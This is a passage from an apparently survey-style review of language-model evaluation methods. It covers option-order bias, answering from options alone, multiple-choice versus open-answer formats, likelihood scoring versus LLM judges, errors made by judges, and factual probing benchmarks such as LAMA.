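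Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled MMLU's options twice and tested ten open models. They counted a question as correct only if the model answered it right in both the original and a shuffled version, then averaged over the two shuffles. By this measure, Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Falcon-40B-Instruct from 54.7% to 39.8%.

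This measure, like the requirement to answer every rewording correctly, can never raise a score, so a drop does not mean that the model did worse on the shuffled test. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses afresh each time on the rest, it will be right both times on s + (1 − s)/16 of the questions. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, that is 75.4%, almost exactly the measured figure. For Falcon-40B-Instruct, it is 43.4%, which leaves 3.6 points unexplained, the most for any of the ten models. Guessing therefore accounts for most of the drops. It also accounts for much of the larger drops that Gupta and colleagues found on mathematics and other problem-solving subjects, where original scores were lower and the models had more to guess.

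### Separating labels from positions

A model that often chooses A may prefer the letter A or whatever comes first in the list. Zheng and colleagues tried to distinguish the two possibilities by changing the labels. They measured the preference by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For a model without a preference, the standard deviation would be close to zero.

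One experiment put the option letters in a random order, such as B, D, A, C, so that each letter could mark any position. If GPT-3.5 had preferred a position, the imbalance between letters should have disappeared, but on MMLU it only fell from 5.5 to 5.1. A second experiment removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option in full. The imbalance fell to 1.0, while accuracy barely changed. Both results suggest that GPT-3.5 preferred certain letters.

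That conclusion does not hold for every model. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had a marked preference without letters, and the preference of two Llama 2 models increased slightly. Removing the letters also changes the scoring rule, because the harness has to compare whole options instead of letters. Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options together with their letters, and the effects varied so much across 11 models that they called the test inconclusive. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than the label in legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. Labels and positions can evidently bias a model toward different options, and which has more influence depends on the model and the task.

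An evaluator can correct for both at once. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, assumes that the probability a model gives to a letter is proportional to

(preference for that letter and its place) × (belief in the option there).

To estimate the model's preference for each letter, the evaluator rotates the options so that each one appears once beside each letter, then averages each letter's log-probability over the rotations. The model's beliefs about the options contribute equally to every letter's average, so the averages differ only because of the letter preference.

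Suppose a question has two options. Based on content alone, the model would give the correct option a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, but it also prefers the letter A to B by 0.7 to 0.3. If the correct option is at A, the model gives A 0.78 and B 0.22. If the correct option is at B, it gives A 0.61 and B 0.39, so it answers wrongly. Averaging each letter's log probabilities across the two orders, then converting back to probabilities that sum to 1, recovers the letter preference of 0.7 to 0.3. In the second order, dividing 0.61 by 0.7 and 0.39 by 0.3 gives scores of 0.87 for A and 1.30 for B, which makes B the answer.

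Rotating the options in every question would quadruple the computation needed for a four-option test. PriDe rotates them in only about 5% of the questions and applies the average preference to the rest. This works if the preference is similar across questions, and accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the preference came from a very different subject. Simpler remedies did little to reduce the imbalance in GPT-3.5's answers. Telling the model that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly left the imbalance at 6.1, and having it reason step by step left it at 4.5.

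### Option order in newer models

Strong recent models are almost unaffected by option order on questions they can answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) covers 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, which measures reasoning and reading more than factual recall. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 97.9% and 98.8% with the options in their original order, and shuffling them changed each score by 0.1 percentage points. GPT-5 switched between right and wrong on five questions. Small models switched on 25% to 30% of the questions, about as often from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

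A model that is right 98% of the time is unsure of few answers, so a preference for one answer position can change few of them. Removing the question makes every answer uncertain, and a strong preference can then appear. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tested models on only the options from 400 legal questions, with the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy varied by 52.8 points depending on the position, and GPT-5.6's by 8.5. This fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's suggestion that order matters when a model is unsure.

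Counting how often a model picks each letter can make a preference look larger than it is. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system answered 50 questions and chose D, the last option, 22 times. Asking each question with the options in three orders and taking the majority answer raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, and the system then chose D 20 times. Only four answers were now wrong, so at least 16 of those 20 choices were right. This means the answer key favoured D, and much of the apparent preference came from correct answers.

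### Answering without seeing the question

GPT-5.6 got about half of the legal questions right from the options alone, wherever the correct one was placed. Shuffling the options can't prevent this, because the model is responding to their content. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) had reported the same ability in four older open models, tested on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, a model that saw only the options did significantly better than always picking the most common answer letter would. Llama-2-70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a program wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have given the answers away.

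They tested three explanations. If a model had memorised the answer key, it should have given the right letter when it saw the question with four blank options or four copies of the correct one. The models hardly ever beat the simple program on either test, so they are unlikely to have memorised the letters, although a model might still recognise the text of a correct answer. Next, they had the models judge each option on its own as true or false. On MMLU and ARC, this worked less well than showing the options together, so the models were probably comparing them. Finally, they had the models guess the missing question and then answer it, which worked about as well as using the options directly. Among 43 ARC cases where Llama-2-70B found the correct answer by guessing a question that one of the options could answer, 42% of the guessed questions matched the original's meaning.

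Reasoning models leave more evidence of how they answer without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC without the questions. The models' written reasoning sometimes relied on crude cues, such as picking the odd one out. One question was about demonstrating a chemical reaction that gives off heat, and its options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the options, correctly chose the car engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. This strategy stopped working when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

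More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the missing question. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the original in 83% of successful attempts and 9% of failed ones. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Still, these figures suggest that some success without the question depends on real knowledge, so a high options-only score doesn't prove that a benchmark is faulty.

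However, the options alone can contain strong cues to the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct answers without seeing the questions. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. By the guessing formula, this means it could identify the answer to 19% of MMLU's questions and 34% of MMLU-Pro's. The six wrong options that a language model added for MMLU-Pro made lucky guesses rarer but seem to have made the correct option easier to recognise. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can use such cues also may not rely on them when it sees the question.

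### Choosing an answer and producing one

*EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested 12 models on 871 art history questions from Italian school exercises and American examinations. The questions came in seven formats, including single-answer multiple choice, filling blanks with or without a list of words, and finding the wrong words in a text. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.6% on multiple choice and 23.9% on filling blanks without a word list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on multiple choice and 6.2% on finding wrong words. Gemini 3.1 Pro varied less, scoring 95.7% on multiple choice, with a gap of 29.4 points between its best and worst formats.

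Spinaci and colleagues conclude that having knowledge and being able to use it in different tasks are distinct capabilities. But their comparison does not isolate the effect of format, because each format had its own questions, and all the questions outside multiple choice were in Italian. They adjusted for language with a regression, but could estimate the effect of language only from the multiple-choice questions.

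Several of their results also point to causes other than a lack of knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fourth-best average over all the formats, but on blanks without a word list it scored far below the 12-model average of about 57%. The models also did worse on blanks with a word list than without one, although the list should help if recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. After adjustment, the odds of a correct answer were 0.26 times those for multiple choice with the list and 0.43 times without it. The scoring rule may explain this, since it allowed small spelling differences only when there was no list. Asking for a short justification along with the answer changed one model's accuracy on blanks with a word list by 40.9 points, which is too much to reflect a difference in knowledge of Renaissance painting. At least some of the low scores more likely came from trouble with the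 required answer format.

Chandak and colleagues controlled for more of these differences by using the same questions in both formats. A model answered each question without seeing the options, and a second language model checked whether the reply matched the correct option. On GPQA Diamond, they kept only questions that two people judged to have a single answer and to be specific enough to answer without options. Accuracy fell by more than 20% compared with multiple choice, and the best models scored 60%. With four options, a model that could produce 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 70%, so guessing probably explains only part of the fall.

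A model could also get different questions right in the two formats. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B answered about 52% correctly when it had to produce the answers itself. Its marks for these free answers agreed poorly with its multiple-choice marks, with a Scott's π of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. If the model had chosen correctly whenever it could produce the answer, and otherwise guessed among four options, the marks would have agreed on 88% of questions, against 51% by chance, and π would have been (0.88 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.75. In 85% of the actual disagreements, the model chose the right option but did not produce the right answer.

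Some of the disagreement may have come from variation between replies, because the two marks came from separate attempts at each problem. Besides letting a model guess, the options let it check its own calculation and try again if its result isn't among them. Chandak and colleagues observed models doing this, which made their multiple-choice replies longer.

Both formats therefore draw on the same stored facts. A model can choose the right option if it knows just enough to reject the others, but to answer an open question it must recall the answer and word it acceptably. A model that chooses correctly but can't produce the answer may have partial knowledge, may have guessed, or may have misunderstood what kind of answer the open question required. A test of whether a chatbot can tell people a fact should use open questions, because users rarely give a chatbot options to choose from.

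Multiple choice still has practical advantages. Byun and Choi point out that it reduces errors in answer extraction. Many questions, such as those that ask which of several statements is true, also make little sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their questions because they were too vague or had several answers, and the remainder were skewed towards science and engineering. Their method wasn't more expensive than multiple choice, partly because the replies were shorter, but the checker might wrongly accept a vague reply or one that gives several answers. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, which would raise suspicion about a model that does well only when another model marks its answers.

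Multiple choice can also be good enough for ranking models of very different ability. When Byun and Choi replaced all of MMLU's wrong options, the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.99, across models that scored from about 24% to 80% on the original test. Rankings changed more when Chandak and colleagues switched from multiple choice to open-ended answers. Several open models fell significantly, while some commercial chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose.

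## Experiments that change how answers are scored

If a new template leads a model to word a correct answer in a way the scoring rule misses, the score falls. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity other researchers have reported. They blame likelihood scoring and rigid text matching. Their alternative is an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether a written reply matches the reference answer.

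### The same templates under two scoring rules

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), and the others were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three benchmarks were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, GPQA Diamond and OpenbookQA (elementary science). The other three, SimpleQA, MATH (mathematics problems) and NarrativeQA (questions about stories), needed written answers. The multiple-choice templates labelled the options with letters or numbers, and some required a fixed phrase, such as "I have chosen option" followed by the label.

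One study scored open models on multiple-choice tests in two ways. The first method took the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer. In the second, the model wrote a reply, and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared it with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini scored the written replies, Gemma 2's accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

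The models' ranking also changed less from template to template. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the rankings from two templates, averaged over all pairs.

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four open models | LLM judge, same four models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

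If two neighbours in a ranking of four models swap places, the correlation is 0.8. An average of 0.92 therefore means that at least 60% of the pairs of templates gave the same order. On GPQA Diamond, the judge raised the average only to 0.50, perhaps because 198 questions are too few to separate small models of similar ability. The figures for seven models are higher partly because the commercial models were well ahead. On ARC-Challenge, the commercial models scored 94% to 96% and the open models 83% to 90%, so part of the order stays the same whatever the template.

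The pattern of Gemma 2's scores also points to a scoring fault. Twelve scores spaced evenly between 25% and 90% would have a standard deviation of about 20 points. The actual standard deviation was 28 points, which means the scores bunched towards the two ends, with some templates leaving the model near chance and others near its best. A model that is about to write "I have chosen option" gives little probability to any label as its next token, so comparing the labels' probabilities may reveal almost nothing about its choice.

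When Hua and colleagues tested the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge raised its average accuracy from 37% to 56% and cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8, so the steadier scores are not due to newer models.

However, a judge isn't always necessary. For MATH, they also used a program that simplifies algebraic expressions before comparing them. With either method, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.96. The multiple-choice comparison replaced option likelihoods with written replies and also replaced a fixed rule with a judge. A good search pattern applied to the written replies might have removed most of the variation too.

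### How a scoring rule misses an answer

Likelihood scoring often uses only the first token after the prompt, but a model trained for conversation may begin with "Sure" and name its choice later. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six models MMLU questions and told them to answer with a single letter. They then compared the letter that had the highest first-token probability to the choice in the written reply.

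| Model | Questions on which the two choices differed | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Llama 2 7B's written answer differed from the letter its first-token probabilities favoured on half of the questions, but the two scoring methods gave accuracies only 6.1 points apart. The gap can be this small because both answers can be wrong, and each can be right where the other is wrong. Scoring written replies doesn't always give a higher score. The model refused to answer every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written replies scored zero there, although its first-token probabilities still favoured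 one letter.

A template can also shift the first-token probabilities directly. When the researchers added a sample question with the answer "C" to show the format for opinion-survey questions, C became Llama 2 70B's most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter. The choices in its written replies were spread more evenly across the options.

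Some forms of likelihood scoring understate a model's ability regardless of the prompt template. Borchmann (2025) argues that ARC-Challenge has seemed harder than its companion test, ARC-Easy, mainly because evaluators scored each option separately, so the model could not compare them.

Extracting the answer from a written reply can also introduce errors. In *My Answer is C*, simple string matching identified the model's choice in only 55% of the survey replies, while a small model trained on 1,000 labelled replies identified it in 99%. Molfese and colleagues (2025) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* that the usual extraction methods often score models too low on multiple-choice tests. A strict answer format makes extraction easier but can stop a model from writing out reasoning that would help it. Extracting answers with a language model introduces other systematic errors.

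The problem is worse for open questions. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compares human marking of 141 short factual answers with exact matching, which accepts an answer only if its wording matches one on a list of reference answers. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepted any reply containing a reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

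A scoring rule can make a model look sensitive to the prompt if it misses more correct answers with one template than with another. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with either of two templates, but the scoring rule misses 1% of its correct answers with one and 30% with the other. Its scores will be about 79% and 56%.

### Asking a model and reading its probabilities

A model's probabilities can also show knowledge that is missing from its written answers. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested six models on their knowledge of English. In one experiment, they compared the probabilities that each model gave to "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". They also asked the model which of the two words was more likely to come next. Other experiments tested whether the models could predict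 a sentence's last word and tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

The direct measurements were nearly always at least as accurate as the questions. The further a task moved from continuing a sentence, the less the models' answers agreed with the direct measurements. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. They suggest the model may have the information but be unable to use it in response to that kind of prompt.

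This result is compatible with the case against likelihood scoring because the two methods use probabilities for different things. Hu and Levy's direct method measures the probability a model assigns to the continuation of an ordinary sentence, which is close to what it learned to predict in training. Scoring by option letter measures the probability of a label after a question. In one experiment, Hu and Levy used labels to ask models whether sentence 1 or sentence 2 was better English, and this generally worked less well than comparing the probabilities of the two sentences. They tested linguistic knowledge in models that are now old, so the result may not apply to facts such as who won a prize.

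### Steady averages and changing answers

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, three students marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, each asked with all 12 prompt templates. The replies came from Gemma 2 for the multiple-choice tests and from GPT-4.1 mini for the others. The mark was the same under every template for 88% of questions on SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 80% on OpenbookQA, 68% on MATH, 66% on NarrativeQA and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Gemma 2 answered the other 24 GPQA questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. People marked these replies, so a rigid scoring rule can't explain the changes.

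The 52% figure exaggerates the effect of a single change of template, because one odd result in 12 is enough to break the agreement. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss' κ, which is 1 when all the templates lead to the same marks and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. If p is the model's accuracy, the probability that two templates lead to different marks on a question is

d = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p).

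For GPQA, κ is 0.67, so d is at most about 16%. For ARC-Challenge, κ is 0.77 and Gemma 2's accuracy is 90%, so d is about 4%.

As with GPT-4o's polite and commanding prompts, these changes mostly cancel out in the average. If the changes on different questions are independent, the standard deviation of the average across templates is √(d/2n), where n is the number of questions. For ARC-Challenge's 1,172 test questions, this gives √(0.042/2,344), or 0.4 points, compared with a measured value of 0.5 points. Gemma 2's average therefore varied about as much as expected from independent changes at this rate.

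The high agreement on SimpleQA is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because a question that the model always gets wrong also counts as agreement. If GPT-4.1 mini could answer only ten of the 50 questions, the six whose marks changed would be a large share of what it appeared to know. The templates also changed the prompts only slightly, mostly by adding a line such as "Let your knowledge shine" before the question.

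Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, measured how much of the inconsistency in single answers goes away when evaluators read the written reply. They altered MMLU questions with typing errors and swapped words, or reordered the options, and calculated the entropy of the answers to each question,

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a),

where P(a) is the share of runs that gave answer a. Entropy is 0 if all the answers are the same, and 0.81 if one of four differs. With typing errors, Llama 2 7B's average was 0.63 for first-token choices and 0.40 for written answers. With reordered options, it was 1.04 and 0.68. Reading the written answer thus removed about a third of the inconsistency. For Mistral 7B, whose replies usually began with the letter, it removed none.

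Meincke and colleagues, Faghih and colleagues, *The Wording Effect* and *Brittlebench* also scored written answers, and all four found that scores on individual questions changed with the prompt. Hua and colleagues changed only the templates, so their results can't rule out effects from rewording the question itself.

The objection is strongest against large swings in average scores that rest on likelihood scoring. It casts doubt on how much of the spread that Sclar and colleagues found for LLaMA-2-70B came from the model's answers, and it is consistent with the leaderboard dispute. Experiments with written answers show that models still often answer the same question differently when the prompt changes, especially if the question is hard, but the average score usually changes by only a few points. An evaluator comparing two models on thousands of questions can therefore worry less about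 the template once the scoring is sound.

### Errors made by the judge

An LLM judge can also make mistakes. Across all six benchmarks in *Flaw or Artifact?*, the judge's marks agreed closely with the majority of the three students (Cohen's κ = 0.92). On NarrativeQA, where it is harder to judge whether a short phrase is right, κ was only 0.67. The choice of judge affected how sensitive one model seemed to the prompt template. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when it marked its own replies, but 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini marked them.

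A judge that usually agrees with people can still give inaccurate scores. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers legal questions, the judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%, so GPT-4o scored 62.1% with the judge and 72.0% with people. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of little-known facts, used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge four models. Its agreement with people was only slightly higher, at about 92%, but most of its errors cancelled out, so the scores differed by only 1.4 points on average and the ranking was the same. GPT-5.6 Sol raised its own score the most, by 2.0 points compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the others, but that difference is too small to show that it favoured itself.

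Judges tend to reject correct answers when the list of reference answers is incomplete or out of date. In a second test, Feng and colleagues had people look up the facts behind 400 answers. Three judges that saw only the reference answers withheld 16% to 20% of the credit that correct answers deserved, and gave wrong answers 3% to 7% of full credit. Feng and colleagues' own grader, which also uses facts retrieved from Wikipedia, withheld 8% of the credit from correct answers.

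One of the three judges withheld 19.8% of the credit for correct answers and gave wrong answers 2.7% of full credit. With this judge, a model that was right on 70% of questions would score 0.70 × 0.802 + 0.30 × 0.027, or 57%. If the judge were equally strict with every template, the score would be too low but would not vary more across templates, so a low spread isn't evidence that a judge is accurate.

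The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how much, a question raised by Hua and colleagues' proposal. They gave 25 judges 250 statements from TruthfulQA, each with two versions of the instruction. For example, one version asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate". They also repeated identical prompts to subtract the judges' ordinary inconsistency.

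On average, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 5.7 points more than repetition alone did. The loss ranged from 1.2 points for Gemma 4 31B to 14.0 for Magistral Small. Claude Haiku gave the same verdict on every repeat but on only 95.6% of the reworded prompts. The loss was 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from one to five, a task in which a small difference in assessment is enough to change the rating.

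The judges in this experiment had no reference answer and had to rely on their own knowledge. Comparing a reply with a known answer is easier, so the effect may be smaller on a benchmark such as SimpleQA. Differences in judging prompts can explain why two teams get different results from the same replies. But an evaluator normally uses one judging prompt throughout, so its wording can't explain differences between templates.

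A judge can change its verdict even when its instructions stay the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini choose the better of two good responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task, though the figure was below 5% for the knowledge tasks. A second, equivalent judging prompt changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases. These figures probably overstate the problem for factual tests, because choosing between two good responses is harder than checking a reply against a reference answer.

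Setting the temperature to zero cut the rate of differing verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan suggests that the remaining changes come from rounding and from how the provider batches requests. But the main experiment also shuffled the order of the two responses between trials. If the temperature-zero trials did too, a judge that always preferred the response shown first would change its verdict about half the time, even with no randomness in the model. The rate did reach 50% on one task.

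Repeating the judgment reduces random changes. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 trials matched the verdict from all 50 trials about 95% of the time, compared with 87% for a single trial. Repetition would not help with an outdated reference answer, because the judge would reject the same correct reply each time.

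## What a model knows and what a prompt gets it to say

If rewording a question turns a model's wrong answer into a right one, the model probably already had some of the necessary information. Researchers have therefore argued that a model knows at least as much as its test score indicates. This argument comes from tests of much smaller models than today's, and it assumes that a right answer always comes from knowledge.

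### Fill-in sentences and the lower bound

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) asked whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For their test, LAMA, they turned each triple into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted the fact as known if the model's most probable word for the gap was correct. Every answer was a single token.

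The largest part of LAMA has 34,039 facts of 41 kinds, with one handwritten sentence template for each kind. BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides of a gap, scored 31.1% in its smaller version and 32.3% in its larger one. The larger version scored 74.5% on one-to-one facts, such as countries and their capitals, but only 24.3% when a subject could have several right answers, such as which countries border a given country.

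Petroni and colleagues knew that some of their sentences worked less well than others, and argued that this made the scores a lower bound on what the model knew. They compared the test to searching a database for "is-working-for" when the relation is stored as "works-for". The search would fail even though the database contained the fact.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, raised the scores by changing only the prompts. They found new wordings by searching Wikipedia for sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, and by translating existing prompts into German and back. They then used a separate set of facts to choose the best prompt for each kind of fact, which raised the smaller BERT's score from 31.1% to 34.1%. Combining many prompts, with weights learned from the same separate facts, raised it to 39.6%. Some small edits made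 a large difference, such as changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the prompt about a player's position, which raised accuracy on those facts by 23.2 points.

BERT didn't change, so it can't have learned any new facts. But Jiang and colleagues chose the prompts by how well they worked on other facts of the same kind, and a prompt chosen this way can add information of its own.

### How a prompt can supply answers

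Let K be the share of facts that a model knows, r the chance that a prompt brings out a known fact, and g the chance of a right answer to an unknown one. The expected score is

A = Kr + (1 − K)g.

The score is a lower bound on K only if lucky answers do not outnumber the known facts that the prompt fails to bring out, that is, if (1 − K)g ≤ K(1 − r). If K is 30%, r is 80% and g is 15%, the score is 34.5%, which is more than the 30% the model knows.

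Guesses are often right on LAMA because some answers occur far more often than others. More than half of its native-language questions have the answer "French", and a program that always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact would score 22.0%. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy for each distinct answer and averaged the results, so that French counted no more than Malayalam. On this measure, the simple program scores 2.2% and the smaller BERT 22.8%, so BERT was doing much more than repeating common answers. However, the gain from combining sentences shrank from 8.5 points to 3.8, which suggests that the new sentences worked partly by making common answers more likely.

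Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, found clearer signs of this. For facts about where people worked, the sentence "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second sentence is about birthplace, but the answers it tends to produce are closer to LAMA's mix of cities. Cao and colleagues measured which answers a prompt tends to produce by hiding the subject, so that BERT had only the rest of the sentence to go on. The closer these answers were to the mix of correct answers in LAMA, the better a set of prompts scored.

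They built a second test in which every answer to a given kind of question was correct equally often. The larger BERT scored 16.5% on it, compared with 30.4% on LAMA. Its five most frequent answers to each kind of question still made up 52% of its replies, although the five most common correct answers now covered less than 8% of the questions. Guessing common answers was therefore correct less often, but that may not explain the whole drop. The evenly spread answers also include more obscure ones, and Petroni and colleagues had found that BERT did better on answers that appeared often in its training text.

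Other additions to a prompt can give away part or all of an answer. Cao and colleagues found that a passage about the subject helped BERT mainly when the passage contained the answer or enough clues to reconstruct it. Solved examples helped BERT give the right type of answer, such as a city, but didn't help it choose the right city.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested whether prompts could produce right answers without any knowledge in the model. Their method, OptiPrompt, replaces the words of a prompt with lists of numbers and adjusts them until the model gives more right answers on a set of training facts. As a control, they applied it to a network with BERT's structure but random parameters, so it had learned nothing. The adjusted prompts still drew some correct answers from it, mostly by making it give the most common answer. For the position a person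 held, AutoPrompt, an earlier automatic method that searches for useful words, had found a prompt containing "explorers voting municipal → consecrated". With this prompt, the trained BERT answered "bishop" for everyone.

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA's facts into two groups. The easy group contained the 10,546 facts that simple programs or retrained blank networks could predict from the training facts. One such program, which learned only associations between words, named the right manufacturer for 62% of products, partly because product names such as "Chevrolet Impala" include the manufacturer. The hard group contained the other 23,493. The table gives the smaller BERT's accuracy.

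| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues' best single sentences | 47.0% | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% | 48.6% |

Hard facts account for about a third of OptiPrompt's gain over the handwritten sentences and a sixth of AutoPrompt's, when each group is weighted by its number of facts. Better prompts therefore brought out some facts that BERT had stored, but most of the improvement came on facts that a program could predict without BERT's knowledge. A better program might also predict some of the hard facts.

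This problem mainly affects researchers who search for the best prompt, since chatbot users rarely tune a prompt on thousands of training facts. Guessing, however, affects every test, so a score is a lower bound on what a model knows only after the evaluator has corrected for guessing. The right correction depends on how predictable the answers are.

### Right under some wordings, most or all

Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that models often gave different answers when the wording of a relation changed. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists this inconsistency among several that count against treating language models as knowledge bases. If a model completes "Dante was born in ___" correctly but fails on "Dante's birthplace is ___", evaluators have to decide whether to count the fact as known.

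One could count a fact as known if the model answers correctly under at least one wording, under most wordings or under all of them. The choice greatly affects the score. Under the one-wording rule, the smaller BERT scores 52.6% on LAMA over the sentences Jiang and colleagues collected, compared with 34.1% for their best single sentences. The next table compares the three rules for facts of different difficulty, assuming that each question is asked in five wordings and the model's errors are independent.

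| Chance of a right answer to each wording | Right at least once | Right at least three times | Right all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (well-known fact) | 100% | 99% | 59% |
| 50% (uncertain fact) | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 20% (guess) | 67% | 6% | 0% |

The all-wordings rule rejects many facts the model knows well, as the strict score in *The Wording Effect* does, and the one-wording rule accepts many guesses, as the lenient score does. The majority rule is the best at separating facts the model knows well from guesses, and adding more wordings makes it more accurate.

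All three rules fail when errors are not independent. A model that calls everyone a politician will be right about every politician under every wording, so consistency alone can't prove knowledge. An evaluator can check for this by changing the subject. If the model also calls painters and footballers politicians, its right answers about politicians are little evidence that it knows their occupations. Cao and colleagues used another version of this check by hiding the subject.

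The best rule also depends on the purpose of the test. One successful wording is enough to show that a model could reveal a dangerous recipe, provided the answer is too specific to guess. A hospital that wants to rely on a model for drug doses needs correct answers to nearly every wording its staff might use. The majority rule suits a general comparison of what models have learned.

### Why a change of wording changes the answer

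A model's probability for an answer is split among all the ways of writing it. Holtzman and colleagues described this in 2021 as competition between surface forms, and an example from Petroni and colleagues shows how it can lead a test to mark a model wrong. Given "Pope Clement VII has the position of ___", the larger BERT gave "cardinal" a probability of about 0.09, "Pope" 0.08 and "pope" 0.07. The two spellings of the right answer totaled about 0.16, but the test counted "cardinal" as BERT's answer. In another example, BERT was marked wrong for completing "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs" instead of "dog". A prompt whose grammar allows only the singular might have prevented this.

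A model can also favour certain answers whatever the question, as Zhao and colleagues found in 2021, and a new wording can change which answers it favours. For example, the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo. The handwritten sentence led BERT to answer "London", the most common answer in the training facts for that question, while OptiPrompt led it to answer "Oslo". The answer can change in this way even if the model has the same information about Hagerup under both prompts. If his name favours Oslo over London by a factor of three, a prompt that favours London by a factor of five will produce "London" (5 to 3), while one that favours London by a factor of two will produce "Oslo" (3 to 2).

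Unfamiliar phrasing is another cause. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

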